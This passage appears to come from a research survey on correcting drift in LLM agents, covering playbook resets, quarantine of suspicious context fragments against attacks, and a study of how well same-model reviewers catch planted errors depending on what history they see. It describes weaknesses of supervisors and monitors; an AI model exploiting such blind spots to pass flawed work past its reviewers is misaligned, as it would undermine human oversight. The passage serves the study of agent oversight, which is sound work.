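| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 89.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 88.8 |

Discarding the playbook would have helped the first agent but lowered the last one's score by 34 points, so no fixed rule about resets would have suited both. The same procedure can also produce both good and bad playbooks for a single model and benchmark. With more detailed feedback on AppWorld, three playbooks for Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. The runs that produced them differed only in the order of the training tasks and in random sampling.

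A partial reset may keep more useful context. The controller that Jamshidi and colleagues designed to resist attacks quarantined an average of only 1.32 suspicious fragments and left the rest of the context in place. This approach needs a reliable way to identify bad fragments, and the agent's own ratings in the playbook experiments were not reliable enough.

A reset also has to clear wherever the error is stored. Clearing the conversation doesn't remove a faulty script saved on disk, and giving another model the whole transcript can pass on the drift, as the stock-trading experiments showed.

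### Supervisors that read the same history

A supervisor that reads the agent's full history may repeat the agent's mistakes, as the judge of the college essays did. Giving the supervisor only the finished work avoids this. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the idea on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had generated. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review the work. The F1 score below combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

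| What the reviewer could see | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 28.6 |
| The full history | 27.1 |
| The original request and the finished work | 23.8 |
| The full history and a first review | 21.7 |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. An earlier version of the paper had also reported a clear advantage over the single review. Song then excluded one run with unverifiable records and found that the fresh review had ranked first in only one of the three runs.

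Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. The experiment may understate the value of a fresh reviewer, because the agent had not made these errors itself. Song cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's.

A fresh supervisor doesn't know what the user ruled out earlier in the conversation, so the harness has to pass on the user's instructions but leave out the agent's account of how well it followed them.

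### The case against borrowing

The repairs used in control theory depend on an error that the controller can measure and a set of parameters that the engineer knows to be safe. An agent that writes reports or negotiates with suppliers often has no measured error, and nobody can list the contexts in which it will behave well.

The size of a change to an agent's playbook is hard to define. A small change in a controller's gain usually has a small effect unless the loop is close to instability. In a playbook, one added sentence can alter the last step of every task, while a thousand words about an unused tool may have no effect. Limiting the number of edited lines therefore doesn't reliably limit the change in behavior.

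*Large Language Models in the Loop* treats the language model as a component that occasionally sets a controller's parameters, using slightly outdated measurements. A formal guarantee for this setup requires both a bound on the model's errors and a control law that keeps small parameter errors from causing large changes in the control input. An agent that acts directly through text and tools usually has neither an error bound nor such a control law.

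The irrigation agent Mímir comes closer, because it measures the water in the soil and has a figure for how much the soil can hold. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, conventional controllers already work well when the state, model and objective are this well defined. A simple rule that refills the soil once half the available water is gone had a penalty of 134.3, compared with 100.9 for Mímir and 790.5 for the historical irrigation schedules. The repairs therefore transfer best to tasks where conventional controllers leave the least need for an agent.

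Software development lies between these extremes. Tests measure some errors exactly, and version control can restore an earlier state of the code but cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.
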